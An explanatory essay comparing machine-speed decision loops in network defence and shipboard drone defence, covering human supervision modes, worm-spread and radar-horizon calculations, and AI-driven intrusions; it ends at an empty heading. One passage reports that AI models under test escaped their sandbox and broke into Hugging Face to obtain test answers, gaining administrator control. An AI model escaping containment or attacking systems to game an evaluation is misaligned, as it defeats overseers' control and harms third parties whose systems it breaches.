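# Machine-speed decision loops in cyber defence and in defending ships against drones

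## What a decision loop is and how people can supervise it

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a defender senses an attack, classifies it, decides on a response, acts and checks the result. Both people and machines run such loops, and some machines finish the cycle before a person could review the individual decision. This tempo is called machine speed, and it is important in defending computer networks against intruders and ships against drones.

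In a typical network incident, a company's file server might start an unfamiliar program at two in the morning. The program reads stored passwords and tries to log in to forty other machines within a minute. Security software on the server matches this behaviour to the pattern of an intrusion and cuts all the server's network connections except one link to the security team. By the time an analyst opens the alert ten minutes later, the software has already cut staff off from their files and stopped any intruder from getting further.

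At sea the event is shorter. A warship's radar picks up a small uncrewed aircraft flying low towards the hull, already inside the range of the ship's longer-range missiles. A gun mount on deck turns, fires a burst of 20-millimetre rounds, checks by radar whether the target is still flying, and fires again. Both scenes are illustrations, but ships do face such attacks. The US destroyer *Spruance* destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East (Bahtic, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, 2026). The gun in the scene resembles Phalanx, a close-in weapon system, which is a short-range mount that forms a ship's last layer of defence. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement that had come within a nautical mile (Ziezulewicz, *A Houthi missile got within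 a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

### The five steps and Boyd's cycle

The steps are easier to see in the gun, because one mount performs all of them. The US Navy's *MK 15*, a fact file on Phalanx, lists its functions as search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Search, detection and tracking are part of sensing, evaluation is classifying, engagement is acting, and kill assessment is checking the result. The list doesn't name a decision, but the choice to fire falls somewhere between evaluation and engagement, and depends on whether the target meets the conditions for firing. People make most of that choice beforehand, when they set the conditions and switch the mount to automatic.

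On the server, the same steps involve more pieces of software. Sensing means recording programs, log-ins and connections. Classifying means comparing those records with known attacks or with the server's usual behaviour. The decision is whether to raise an alert, stop the program, disable an account or isolate the machine. Disabling accounts and isolating machines are forms of containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading. Checking means looking for the same behaviour on other machines, since the intruder may have moved to them before the connections were cut.

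Most writing on decision loops goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who described conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Observing corresponds to sensing, and orienting roughly to classifying. The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* also labels the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test". It shows checking the result as feedback into observation, not as a separate box, so each action also tests whether the defender had understood the situation.

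Boyd's idea of orientation is much broader than classification. It includes genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and taking ideas apart and recombining them. In his diagram, an arrow marked "implicit guidance and control" runs from orientation straight to action, bypassing the decision. For example, a trained pilot breaks away from a threat without weighing options. An automatic gun does something loosely similar. Its orientation, if the word applies, consists of whatever its engineers and operators put in beforehand, and it will be wrong wherever they failed to foresee the situation.

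Boyd looked for variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative, and did not treat tempo as the only way to succeed, according to Grant Hammond's foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025). Hammond says that popular accounts, which reduce the loop to a race won by the quicker side, are a widespread misreading. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), written by a security practitioner, complains that vendors who invoked Boyd "fixate on the idea of 'speed'". This matters in practice because an intruder who knows which behaviour triggers isolation can imitate it and make the company's own software take its servers offline, and a quicker loop only makes that happen sooner.

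### The time budget

Speed still sets a floor. The time budget, T, is the time between the first usable detection of an attack and the harm the attack would cause. A defence can work only if

t_detect + t_classify + t_decide + t_act < T

Since the budget starts with the first usable signal, t_detect is the time the system takes to turn that signal into something it can work with, such as an alert on a network or a track on a ship. A track is the combat system's continuing record of one object. The time t_act runs until the action takes effect, so it includes a shell's flight time or the time a command to isolate a server takes to reach that server.

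Rearranged, the condition gives the time left for deciding:

t_decide < T − (t_detect + t_classify + t_act)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone will hit a ship 40 seconds after the radar first picks it up. Detection takes 4 seconds, classification takes 6, and a shot needs 10 to reach the target. That leaves 20 seconds to decide whether to fire, which may be enough for an officer to look at a screen and answer. If the crew also want time for a second shot in case the first misses, they need 3 seconds to check the result and another 10 for the second shot, which leaves 7 seconds for both decisions together. If the radar picks up the drone only 25 seconds before impact, 5 seconds remain for the first decision and there is no time for a second shot.

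The defender can lengthen T by sensing further out, or shorten one of the four terms. Advance authorisation can bring only one of these, t_decide, close to zero. A person gives permission beforehand for a defined class of actions under stated conditions, so the human decision comes before the clock starts. Close-in weapons are an example. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes them as built for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times", for use when a threat is seconds from impact.

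Speeding up one step of the loop does little good if another stays slow. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HermeticWiper, a program that Russia released into Ukrainian networks on the eve of the February 2022 invasion. It made computers unusable by deleting software they need to start. Within hours, engineers had analysed the code and published signatures that other defenders could use to recognise it, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. Detection and classification were quick by ordinary standards, but Lohn and colleagues say it was unclear whether the response was fast enough for victims whose networks the attackers had already entered. They argue that speed should be judged by whether defenders act before attackers reach their goals, which takes months in some attacks and hardly any time in others. An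 automated response is therefore worth its risks only when defenders have little time, and a single network may face both slow and fast attacks in the same week.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

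Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, but describes both matches as only rough.

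One of the gaps between the two vocabularies matters for ships. Under the directive an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, so a single human choice can cover several shots. A general class of targets, such as every aircraft of a certain model, does not count as a specific group. A captain who authorises a gun to fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed has therefore authorised a class. By the Pentagon's definition the gun is then an autonomous weapon, however closely the captain watches it. (These definitions may change: a White House memorandum of 2026 ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.)

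The same equipment can run in more than one mode. According to Just Security, the Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and its American maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts a human in the loop. The current version of the Phalanx gun can also run through every step automatically. It has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from its manufacturer, RTX.

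The mode can also change during a single event, because the time left to decide shrinks as the attack proceeds. When a slow drone is still a minute away, an operator can study the infrared picture and approve the shot. If a second drone then appears much closer, the crew may switch the gun to automatic and keep a hand near the control that stops it. In the last few seconds that control is of little use, because the burst will be over before anyone understands what the gun is firing at. Supervision is then only nominal, even though the gun is still on the same setting. On a network, the mode more often varies with the target. A security team may let its software isolate laptops without approval but require approval for the server that handles everyone's log-ins, so both modes can apply to one intrusion within minutes.

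Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that if a machine finishes an action before a human could intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, and supervision becomes a formality that an enemy can plan around. He would base the level of human involvement on each action's stakes and whether it can be reversed. Machines would take low-stakes, reversible steps alone. Before an irreversible step, the system would pause for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. It would also hand control back to a person whenever trust in its sensor data fell.

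The proposal looks sensible for much of cyber defence, but it is harder to apply to a ship's last layer of defence, where firing and waiting are both irreversible. If a gun aborts because nobody has answered, the drone is free to hit the ship. Advance authorisation partly solves this by letting the captain consider the stakes beforehand, but it depends on the captain having foreseen the situation that arises. How much a supervisor can add in the few seconds that remain is a separate, empirical question.

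### Automation, autonomy and learning

Discussions of these systems often confuse fixed automation, systems that choose among responses, and machine learning. Fixed automation always gives the same response to a given trigger, such as blocking a file that matches a known signature. A more elaborate system chooses its response according to the situation. It might isolate one machine but only disable an account on another, or rank several incoming targets and engage the most urgent first. Machine learning is a way to produce the rules for either kind of system by adjusting a program on data or through trial and error, instead of having an engineer write them by hand.

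The Pentagon's definitions depend on who selects the target, and none of them mentions learning. A gun like Phalanx, which went to sea in 1980, can search, evaluate and fire using rules that engineers wrote in advance, so it can be autonomous without having learned anything. The reverse is common on networks, where a detector may have learned everything it does from data but have no power to act. Lohn and colleagues, who separate autonomy for detection from autonomy for action, report that as of mid-2023 most efforts to bring AI into cyber defence went into detecting intrusions so that people could then choose the response.

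The word "autonomous" means different things in the two fields. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers attacked and defended one another with no people taking part. Lohn and colleagues note that the competitors used almost no machine learning and that humans had prescribed most of their techniques, and conclude that they were "not particularly autonomous". The Pentagon's test is only whether an operator has to intervene, so a weapon that worked in the same way would count as autonomous. The Pentagon's definition is more useful for questions of supervision, because a person who cannot intervene in time is in the same position whether an engineer wrote the system's rules or the system learned them in training.

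Learning makes it harder for people to know beforehand what a system will do. An engineer can list the conditions under which a rule-based gun fires, but has to test a trained program to find out how it behaves. Tests so far have used networks much simpler than real ones. In the second CAGE challenge, a competition for learned cyber defenders, the simulated network had thirteen computers and 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning entry considered 36. Lohn and colleagues count a thousand possible actions on ten computers, if each computer runs ten programs and each program has ten security settings. On a real network, observations may also be incomplete, or false because an attacker has planted them.

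### The two settings compared

Military writers use "kinetic" for physical force, such as firing a shell or a missile. Radio jamming and cutting off a server are non-kinetic. This distinction accounts for much of the difference between cyber defence and defending ships against drones, although a non-kinetic act can still hurt people, for example if a hospital depends on the server.

| | Intrusion into a computer network | Drone attack on a ship |
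|---|---|---|
| What limits the defender's speed | Telling hostile activity from ordinary use, then getting a command to every affected machine | The range at which sensors pick up the drone, the drone's speed, and the flight time of the shell or missile |
| What an error costs | A false alarm interrupts a service; a missed attack may mean stolen or destroyed data | A false alarm may bring down a friendly or civilian aircraft; a missed attack may kill crew and cripple the ship |
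| Whether the defender can undo the action | Usually: staff can reconnect the server or restore the account, though not the lost hours | Not after a hit; jamming can stop at any moment |
| Who may be harmed | The defender's own users, and people who rely on the service | The crew, and people in nearby ships and aircraft |
| How well the defender can identify the attacker | Poorly at first, since intruders work through stolen accounts and other people's computers | The object shows up on sensors; who sent it, and against whom, may stay unclear |

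A ship's crew can see a drone without knowing its target. In December 2023 the US destroyer *Mason* shot down an attack drone that was heading towards it, and officials said afterwards that they were not sure the ship had been the target, as Correll reported in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (2023). The crew had to act on the drone's course without knowing what its sender intended. Network defenders know even less about who is attacking, but they can contain an attack without knowing, because they are acting on machines they already own. A security team can isolate a server first and find out who broke in afterwards, and the agents that Lohn and colleagues envisage stay inside the defended network for the same reason. A ship's gun always acts on something outside the ship, so the crew, or the people who set its firing conditions, must have judged that object hostile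 before the gun fires.

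## How quickly intruders move through a computer network

Isolating a server helps only if the intruder has not already moved to another machine, which can take anywhere from seconds to weeks. The fastest intrusions are worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone directing them. Worms are also the easiest intrusions to analyse, because their early growth follows an equation epidemiologists use for infectious diseases.

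### Worms and the cost of a minute's delay

The equation sorts vulnerable computers into susceptible and infected ones. If i is the infected fraction, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per second early in the outbreak. Growth is proportional to i because every infected machine spreads the worm, and to 1 − i because attempts on machines that already have the worm achieve nothing. While i is small, the second factor is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially and double every (ln 2)/β seconds. For a worm that picks its targets at random, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), give the contact rate as

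β = rN/2³²

where r is the number of addresses each infected machine probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of addresses available on the internet of that time.

The Slammer worm began to spread through Microsoft database software early on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports from traffic records that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of all vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, a growth rate β of about 0.082 per second. At that rate, a defence that starts one minute later faces 2^(60/8.5), or about 133, times as many infected machines. The measured doubling time is uncertain by about a second either way, so the factor could be anything from 80 to 256. The same delay would have mattered far less against Code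 Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, because one minute added only about 2% to its infections.

Each copy of Slammer sent out about 4,000 probes a second on average during its early growth. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for β implies a doubling time of about 10 seconds. This is close to the measured value, particularly since 75,000 is a lower bound.

The factor of 133 is still an idealisation. Slides on the outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, show that Slammer behaved like a textbook worm for only about 40 seconds. Every copy sent probes as fast as its connection allowed, so the copies soon competed with one another for bandwidth. After about three minutes the worm had reached its full rate of 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed. It would have run short of targets soon afterwards anyway. For a worm that starts from a single machine,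 the equation gives the time to reach an infected fraction i as

t(i) = (1/β) × [ln(N − 1) + ln(i/(1 − i))]

With unlimited bandwidth, the Slammer worm would have infected 1% of vulnerable machines in 81 seconds and 90% in 165 seconds. Because of network congestion, it took somewhat longer to reach 90%, though still less than ten minutes, and no defender reacted quickly enough to use the extra time.

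People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. According to Moore and colleagues, even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine, so they relieved congestion but didn't limit the spread. Slammer was unusually easy to block because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that carried little else of importance. Blocking a worm that spread through ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion it caused contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

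### How fast containment must be

*Internet Quarantine* estimates the reaction time a defence would need, which covers detecting the worm, warning everyone taking part, and starting to block it. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second. Moore and colleagues counted a defence as fully effective if it held infections to 1% after 24 hours. They ran at least 100 simulations of each case and used the 95th percentile, because a few lucky early hits can make a worm spread much faster than average.

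If every machine on the internet took part, blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. Blocking any message that contained the worm's code worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, because one signature of that code covers every copy of the worm, while each newly infected machine has to be added to a list of addresses. Against a worm sending 1,000 probes a second, defenders had to react within two minutes even when they used signatures. Slammer grew about as fast as a worm sending 970 probes a second would in a population of 360,000 machines, so defenders would also have had roughly two minutes to react to it.

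These are best cases, since nobody can make the whole internet take part. When three quarters of customer networks joined, with a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Enlisting the 40 best-connected internet providers kept that share under 5%. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest. Fast reactions therefore don't make up for gaps in coverage. A company that can isolate a laptop in a second gains little if the worm can still spread through old equipment that the company's security software doesn't reach.

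The exact thresholds depend on the internet of 2001 and on worms that choose targets at random. Worms that target nearby addresses more often or work from a prepared list can spread faster.

### Measuring directed intrusions

Defenders measure a directed intrusion, in which a person or a program chooses each step, in time intervals, because no single growth rate describes it. The closest counterpart to a worm's doubling time is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. Defenders have that long to isolate the first computer while it is the only one affected.

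Security companies calculate breakout times by reconstructing their customers' intrusions from logs, and they usually also sell faster detection or response. Their averages cannot include intrusions that nobody noticed or intruders who were stopped on the first machine. A few slow cases can raise the mean, and the fastest recorded time describes only one case. A team deciding whether to let software act alone therefore cannot use either figure to estimate how often an intruder would move on before its staff could respond.

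Figures from 2026 also show that the reported speed of an intrusion depends heavily on which stage is timed. The security company Kaspersky studied attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that used CyberStrikeAI, a tool in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. According to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, the attackers needed two minutes to establish themselves and three to four days to take over the network.

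The shortest time to data theft comes from Microsoft, which found AI agents that searched the code-sharing site GitHub for access keys left there by mistake and used them to take data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OKDIARIO puts the time from forgotten key to theft at five minutes. An intruder with a valid key to the data does not need to break out to a second computer, so a defence tuned to breakout time would miss the theft.

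The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes an FBI post about ARTEX, an openly available AI tool for security testing that criminals and state-aligned hackers have adopted. According to the FBI, which has no product to sell, ARTEX can get from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-like control, in under three hours. The FBI is describing what the tool can do and does not present the figure as an average. The figure is also not a breakout time, because the measurement starts before the break-in and ends at privileged access.

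Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of log-in details in less than six hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the attack. The six hours include preparation, and the attacker worked from one victim's cloud systems to steal thousands of credentials belonging to others, so the figure doesn't show how long the first victim had to respond. Like the figures from Kaspersky, Microsoft and the FBI, it describes particular attacks or the reach of a tool, and is not a mean or median. Together, these figures show that intruders can move within minutes, but not how often they do.

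### From a published patch to an attack

Speed also matters before a break-in. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack machines whose owners haven't installed it. Until recently, this took expertise that few people had. A 2020 Mandiant analysis found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. The AI company Anthropic, which cites this analysis, tested how much its model Claude Mythos Preview could shorten the work. From 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, the model built eight working attacks without human help. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) contrasts the model's speed with the weeks or months that attackers needed before.

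This was a laboratory test by a company that sells the model. Anthropic points out that a real campaign must also find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. A case from late August 2026 gives a better idea of the whole interval. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the print-management program PaperCut. OKDIARIO reports that researchers had working AI-written attacks within a day. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that four days after the flaws became known, someone launched a campaign against hundreds of organisations, probably with AI help. This is one prominent case, and attackers may well have taken longer in others.

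For some flaws the interval is zero, because attackers find them before any patch exists. IT-Administrator reports that Google counted an average of eight such flaws under attack each month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. Not every published attack works. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes hundreds of attack programs that did nothing, which appeared online after patches for two flaws in the web language PHP came out on 21 October. Defenders had to check each one, which took time away from real threats. Counting published attack programs would make the interval look shorter than it was.

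### Attacks that AI agents have run

AI agents can carry out long sequences of steps without a person choosing each one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, whose operators used its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and disrupted it about ten months before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, according to Dan Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium. An AI provider that notices an attacker can cut off the attacker's access to the model, which protects every target at once from further use of that model and doesn't require access to the victims' networks.

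This protection is weaker when attackers use models on their own computers or through someone else's account. Stolen access is itself a business. Help Net Security reports that in one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the owner's credentials were revoked.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without a person directing the attack. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and with some safeguards disabled. The models escaped this environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model did much of the work, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

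SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by a security vendor, reports that the campaign lasted about 108 hours, from 9 to 13 July. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need about 60 days of nonstop work to review them all. But defenders had days to stop the campaign, and they didn't need to review every action to do so.

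Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained the intrusion. The intruders were active inside its systems from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters reporting in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. By then they had gained administrator control over several internal clusters of computers. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets. The security team's response was slow compared with the gun on a ship's deck, but quick enough to prevent wider damage to customers' data, at least against agents that wanted test answers. An intruder trying to destroy data could have done so in the same two days.

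OpenAI noticed much later. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. According to the Reuters account, OpenAI staff found evidence in their logs over the following weekend, and the two companies first spoke about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI disputes unspecified details of that account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts from an OpenAI talk that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI's agents had used by the time OpenAI asked it to.

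The same timeline shows that OpenAI had much more time to respond than Hugging Face. Its agents first gained indirect internet access on 26 May. On 4 July their activity overloaded an internal server and caused an outage, after which OpenAI revoked credentials and repaired the flaw the agents had used. The agents then got out again through a different flaw. OpenAI had responded to the visible fault but missed what the agents were doing, and repairing the first flaw sooner would not have closed the second. OpenAI now says that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI rejects the allegations.

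Investigators were also short of time. Commercial AI models refused on safety grounds to help analyse the malicious code, so the team at Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model. Jones says this cut the analysis from days to hours. Tanium sells tools for automating such work, but the example doesn't depend on its products.

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. In its 16 November report on criminals and spies, Google described one that covered part of an attack. It had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed. The system examined new patches, wrote attacks based on them and launched those attacks with no person in between. The server also held data stolen from victims, and Help Net Security reports that the operator seemed interested in French media,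 entertainment and education websites.

Google does not say how long this system took to go from patch to attack. The system was discovered because its operator left the server open, and press accounts of Google's report mention no victim who noticed the attacks and no defence that stopped them. A comment in one of its files described it as a "pilot", so it may have been an early trial. Automating the first break-in also does not automate the rest of an intrusion. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous intrusions in three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Such intrusions by criminal and espionage groups were therefore still a forecast, although OpenAI's agents had already carried one out by accident.

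### How many intrusions need a machine-speed answer

When Google announced the report, it argued that defending against machine-speed threats at human speed "isn't feasible" and promoted its own automated defence product. The claim is right for a worm like Slammer and for an exposed key that leads to theft in five minutes. It does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion or the Kaspersky cases that took three to four days. In those cases each step was fast, but the attackers needed many steps, and each one gave the defender another chance to notice.

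Today's AI tools also make intruders easier to detect. Google says the tools "trade stealth for velocity", since they produce unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in code. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that such attacks can cause telltale bursts of activity, though many still succeed through basic security gaps. Google expects later versions to be harder to spot. If so, defenders would have less time to respond because the first usable detection would come later, even if the attack ran no faster.

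How much time defenders have depends largely on what they do before an attack. A patch for the flaw that Slammer used had existed for months. Patching reduces N in the worm equation and so lowers β in proportion. In the idealised calculation, Slammer infects 750 machines in 81 seconds. If owners had patched half the vulnerable machines beforehand, it would have taken 163 seconds, and if they had patched nine tenths, nearly 14 minutes. In 14 minutes an engineer on duty could approve a block prepared in advance, although in 2003 many sites took up to an hour to put one in place. Segmentation, which divides a network so that each machine can reach only a few others, also slows a worm. It forces a directed intruder to take more steps, each of which takes time and may raise an alert.

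Patching and segmentation both have limits. After Code Red, most owners took sixteen days to remove the flaw, and thousands of machines still had it six weeks later. Patching has not improved much since. According to Verizon figures that Jones cites, organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. Slow patching is also more dangerous than it was, because a published patch now helps attackers find the flaw sooner. Patching does nothing against someone who logs in with a stolen password. The simulations with internet providers suggest that segmentation has to be nearly complete to stop a fast worm.

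At the first alert, a security team often can't tell whether it has two minutes or three days to respond. Automatically disconnecting one laptop is a sensible precaution because it is easy to undo, but shutting down a whole network on the same evidence is harder to justify. In the attacks Kaspersky studied, only software could have acted within the first two minutes, but staff would have had days to make later decisions.

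## How long a ship has when drones attack

Once a ship's radar has measured a drone's distance and speed, the crew can divide distance by speed to calculate when it will arrive, whereas the first alert on a network rarely shows how fast the intruder will move. The crew have less control over how far away the drone is when the radar first detects it. The curve of the earth limits that distance for anything that flies close to the water.

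### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the bulge of the sea hides low objects beyond the horizon. From an antenna at height h, the line of sight touches the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which lets them reach a little further. Engineers usually allow for this by calculating with a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the formula becomes

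d = 4.12 × √h

A target above the water has a horizon of its own, and the radar can first detect it when the two horizons meet. The greatest possible detection distance is therefore

d = 4.12 × (√h_antenna + √h_target)

For an antenna 16 metres above the water and a missile skimming the waves at a height of 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. At 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 89 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for a drone and for an uncrewed surface vessel carrying explosives. The heights and speeds are illustrative, though the drone's 50 metres a second is close to the cruising speed of Iran's Shahed one-way attack drones.

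| Attacker | Height | Speed | Distance at first detection | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, at the horizon | 5 m | 290 m/s | 26 km | 89 seconds |
| Drone, at the horizon | 5 m | 50 m/s | 26 km | 8.6 minutes |
| Drone, late detection | 5 m | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 seconds |
| Explosive boat, at the horizon | 1 m | 20 m/s | 21 km | 17 minutes |
| Explosive boat, late detection | 1 m | 20 m/s | 2 km | 100 seconds |

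When a crew spots a single slow drone early, they have minutes to respond, enough time for an officer to study it, ask other ships about it and decide what to do. Crews come under pressure when they detect drones late, are unsure what they have detected, or face large numbers of drones or raids that mix drones with missiles.

The missile takes 89 seconds to reach the ship after crossing the horizon, but the crew have less time than that to decide. Suppose they want to stop it 13 km out, so that they have a second chance if the first shot misses. The missile gets there 44 seconds after it crosses the horizon. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second, an invented figure, needs about 22 seconds to reach that point. That leaves the crew about 22 seconds to detect the missile, classify it and decide.

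A taller mast adds little warning time, because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna from 16 to 25 metres adds about 4 km, or 14 seconds of warning against the missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km for the same missile, which would take more than 13 minutes to cover that distance. Few radars could detect such a small object that far away, but even a fraction of that warning time would be a large gain. This is one reason a warship is much safer with aircraft overhead.

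### Late detection and doubtful identity

At best, a ship detects a drone at the horizon. A small drone returns a weak radar echo, and waves can hide a drone boat that sits low in the water. European Security & Defence quotes Mark Byfield of Chess Dynamics, a British company that sells naval sensors, as saying that engineers often designed ships' radars to find larger objects such as other ships or incoming missiles. Drones launched from nearby may be the hardest to find, because they can be smaller than drones that have to carry fuel for a long flight. In the table, a crew that first detects a drone at 5 km instead of 26 km has almost seven minutes less to respond.

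Once a drone is on the screen, the crew have to work out what it is. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes this work in the darkened rooms where 10 to 20 sailors at a time track everything around a ship. One serving officer says that crews can recognise a missile from Yemen by its speed and origin, but that drones "just act like airplanes", and aircraft may be friendly or hostile. A former destroyer commander says that crews learn to select an unknown track, verify it and then check it again. He says this is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with fifteen, and harder still when missiles and drones are also in the air.

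If one sailor spent 30 seconds on these checks for each of fifteen tracks, they would take seven and a half minutes, which is most of the time a low drone needs to arrive from the horizon. Several sailors can share the work, but they then need time to agree on each track with the other ships in the group. Rushing the checks risks shooting down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter during a long drone and missile attack.

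Boats pose a similar problem near a coast. In Byfield's example, an operator has to decide from a camera image whether a fast object is an explosive boat or "just a jet boat". A boat moving at 20 metres a second gets 200 metres closer for every ten seconds the operator takes to decide.

### How many drones one gun can stop

A crew with plenty of time for each drone can still run out of time for all of them. The following illustration uses invented figures. A gun can engage drones between 2,000 and 300 metres from the ship, and several drones fly towards it side by side at 50 metres a second. They cross those 1,700 metres in 34 seconds. The gun needs 6 seconds to aim at a drone, fire and check the result. If a person also spends t_a seconds approving each engagement before the gun can start it, the number of drones it can deal with is the whole-number part of

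n = 34 / (6 + t_a)

The gun can complete five engagements in the 34 seconds if it doesn't need a separate approval for each drone. If each drone needs an approval that takes 5 seconds, the gun completes three, and the last two drones in a raid of five get through. If an officer approves the whole raid before it comes into range, approval takes none of the 34 seconds, and the gun can engage all five.

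The officer can approve the raid early only if the crew identify it early. Five approvals of 5 seconds each take 25 seconds, during which the drones fly 1,250 metres, so the officer has to begin when they are at least 3,250 metres away. If the crew identify the drones at 5 km, there is a minute before they come into range, enough for twelve approvals. If the crew identify them only at 2,500 metres, there is time for two. The officer could also approve the next drone while the gun is firing at the current one, so that only the first approval delays the gun and it completes four engagements instead of three.

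The spacing of the drones matters as much as their number. If they arrive 3 seconds apart instead of together, each one enters and leaves the gun's range 3 seconds after the one before, so the gun can stop ten before one gets past. If it has to wait 5 seconds for approval to engage each drone, it still stops only three. If the drones arrive at least 6 seconds apart and the gun doesn't have to wait for approvals, it can keep up until its ammunition runs out. A saturation attack is one with more simultaneous threats than the defender can engage in time, and whether a raid saturates a ship depends on how closely the attacker can time the arrivals.

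The example assumes that the gun never misses. If each engagement succeeded four times out of five, the chance of stopping all five drones would be only about one in three. But the example also gives the ship a single gun, whereas a destroyer has longer-range missiles, a larger gun and often helicopters as well. Byfield says that one shell timed to burst in the air can destroy three or four drones that fly close together.

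A mixed raid also makes it harder to choose the order of engagements, because the nearest attacker may not be the first to arrive. Byfield describes the usual logic as taking the nearest target first and working outwards, which is sensible when all the attackers fly at the same speed. But a drone 1,500 metres away is 30 seconds from the ship, while a missile 6 km away is 21 seconds from it. The missile would cross the gun's range in less than 6 seconds, leaving time for one engagement at most. A crew busy with the nearest drone could easily notice it too late.

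### The Red Sea from October 2023

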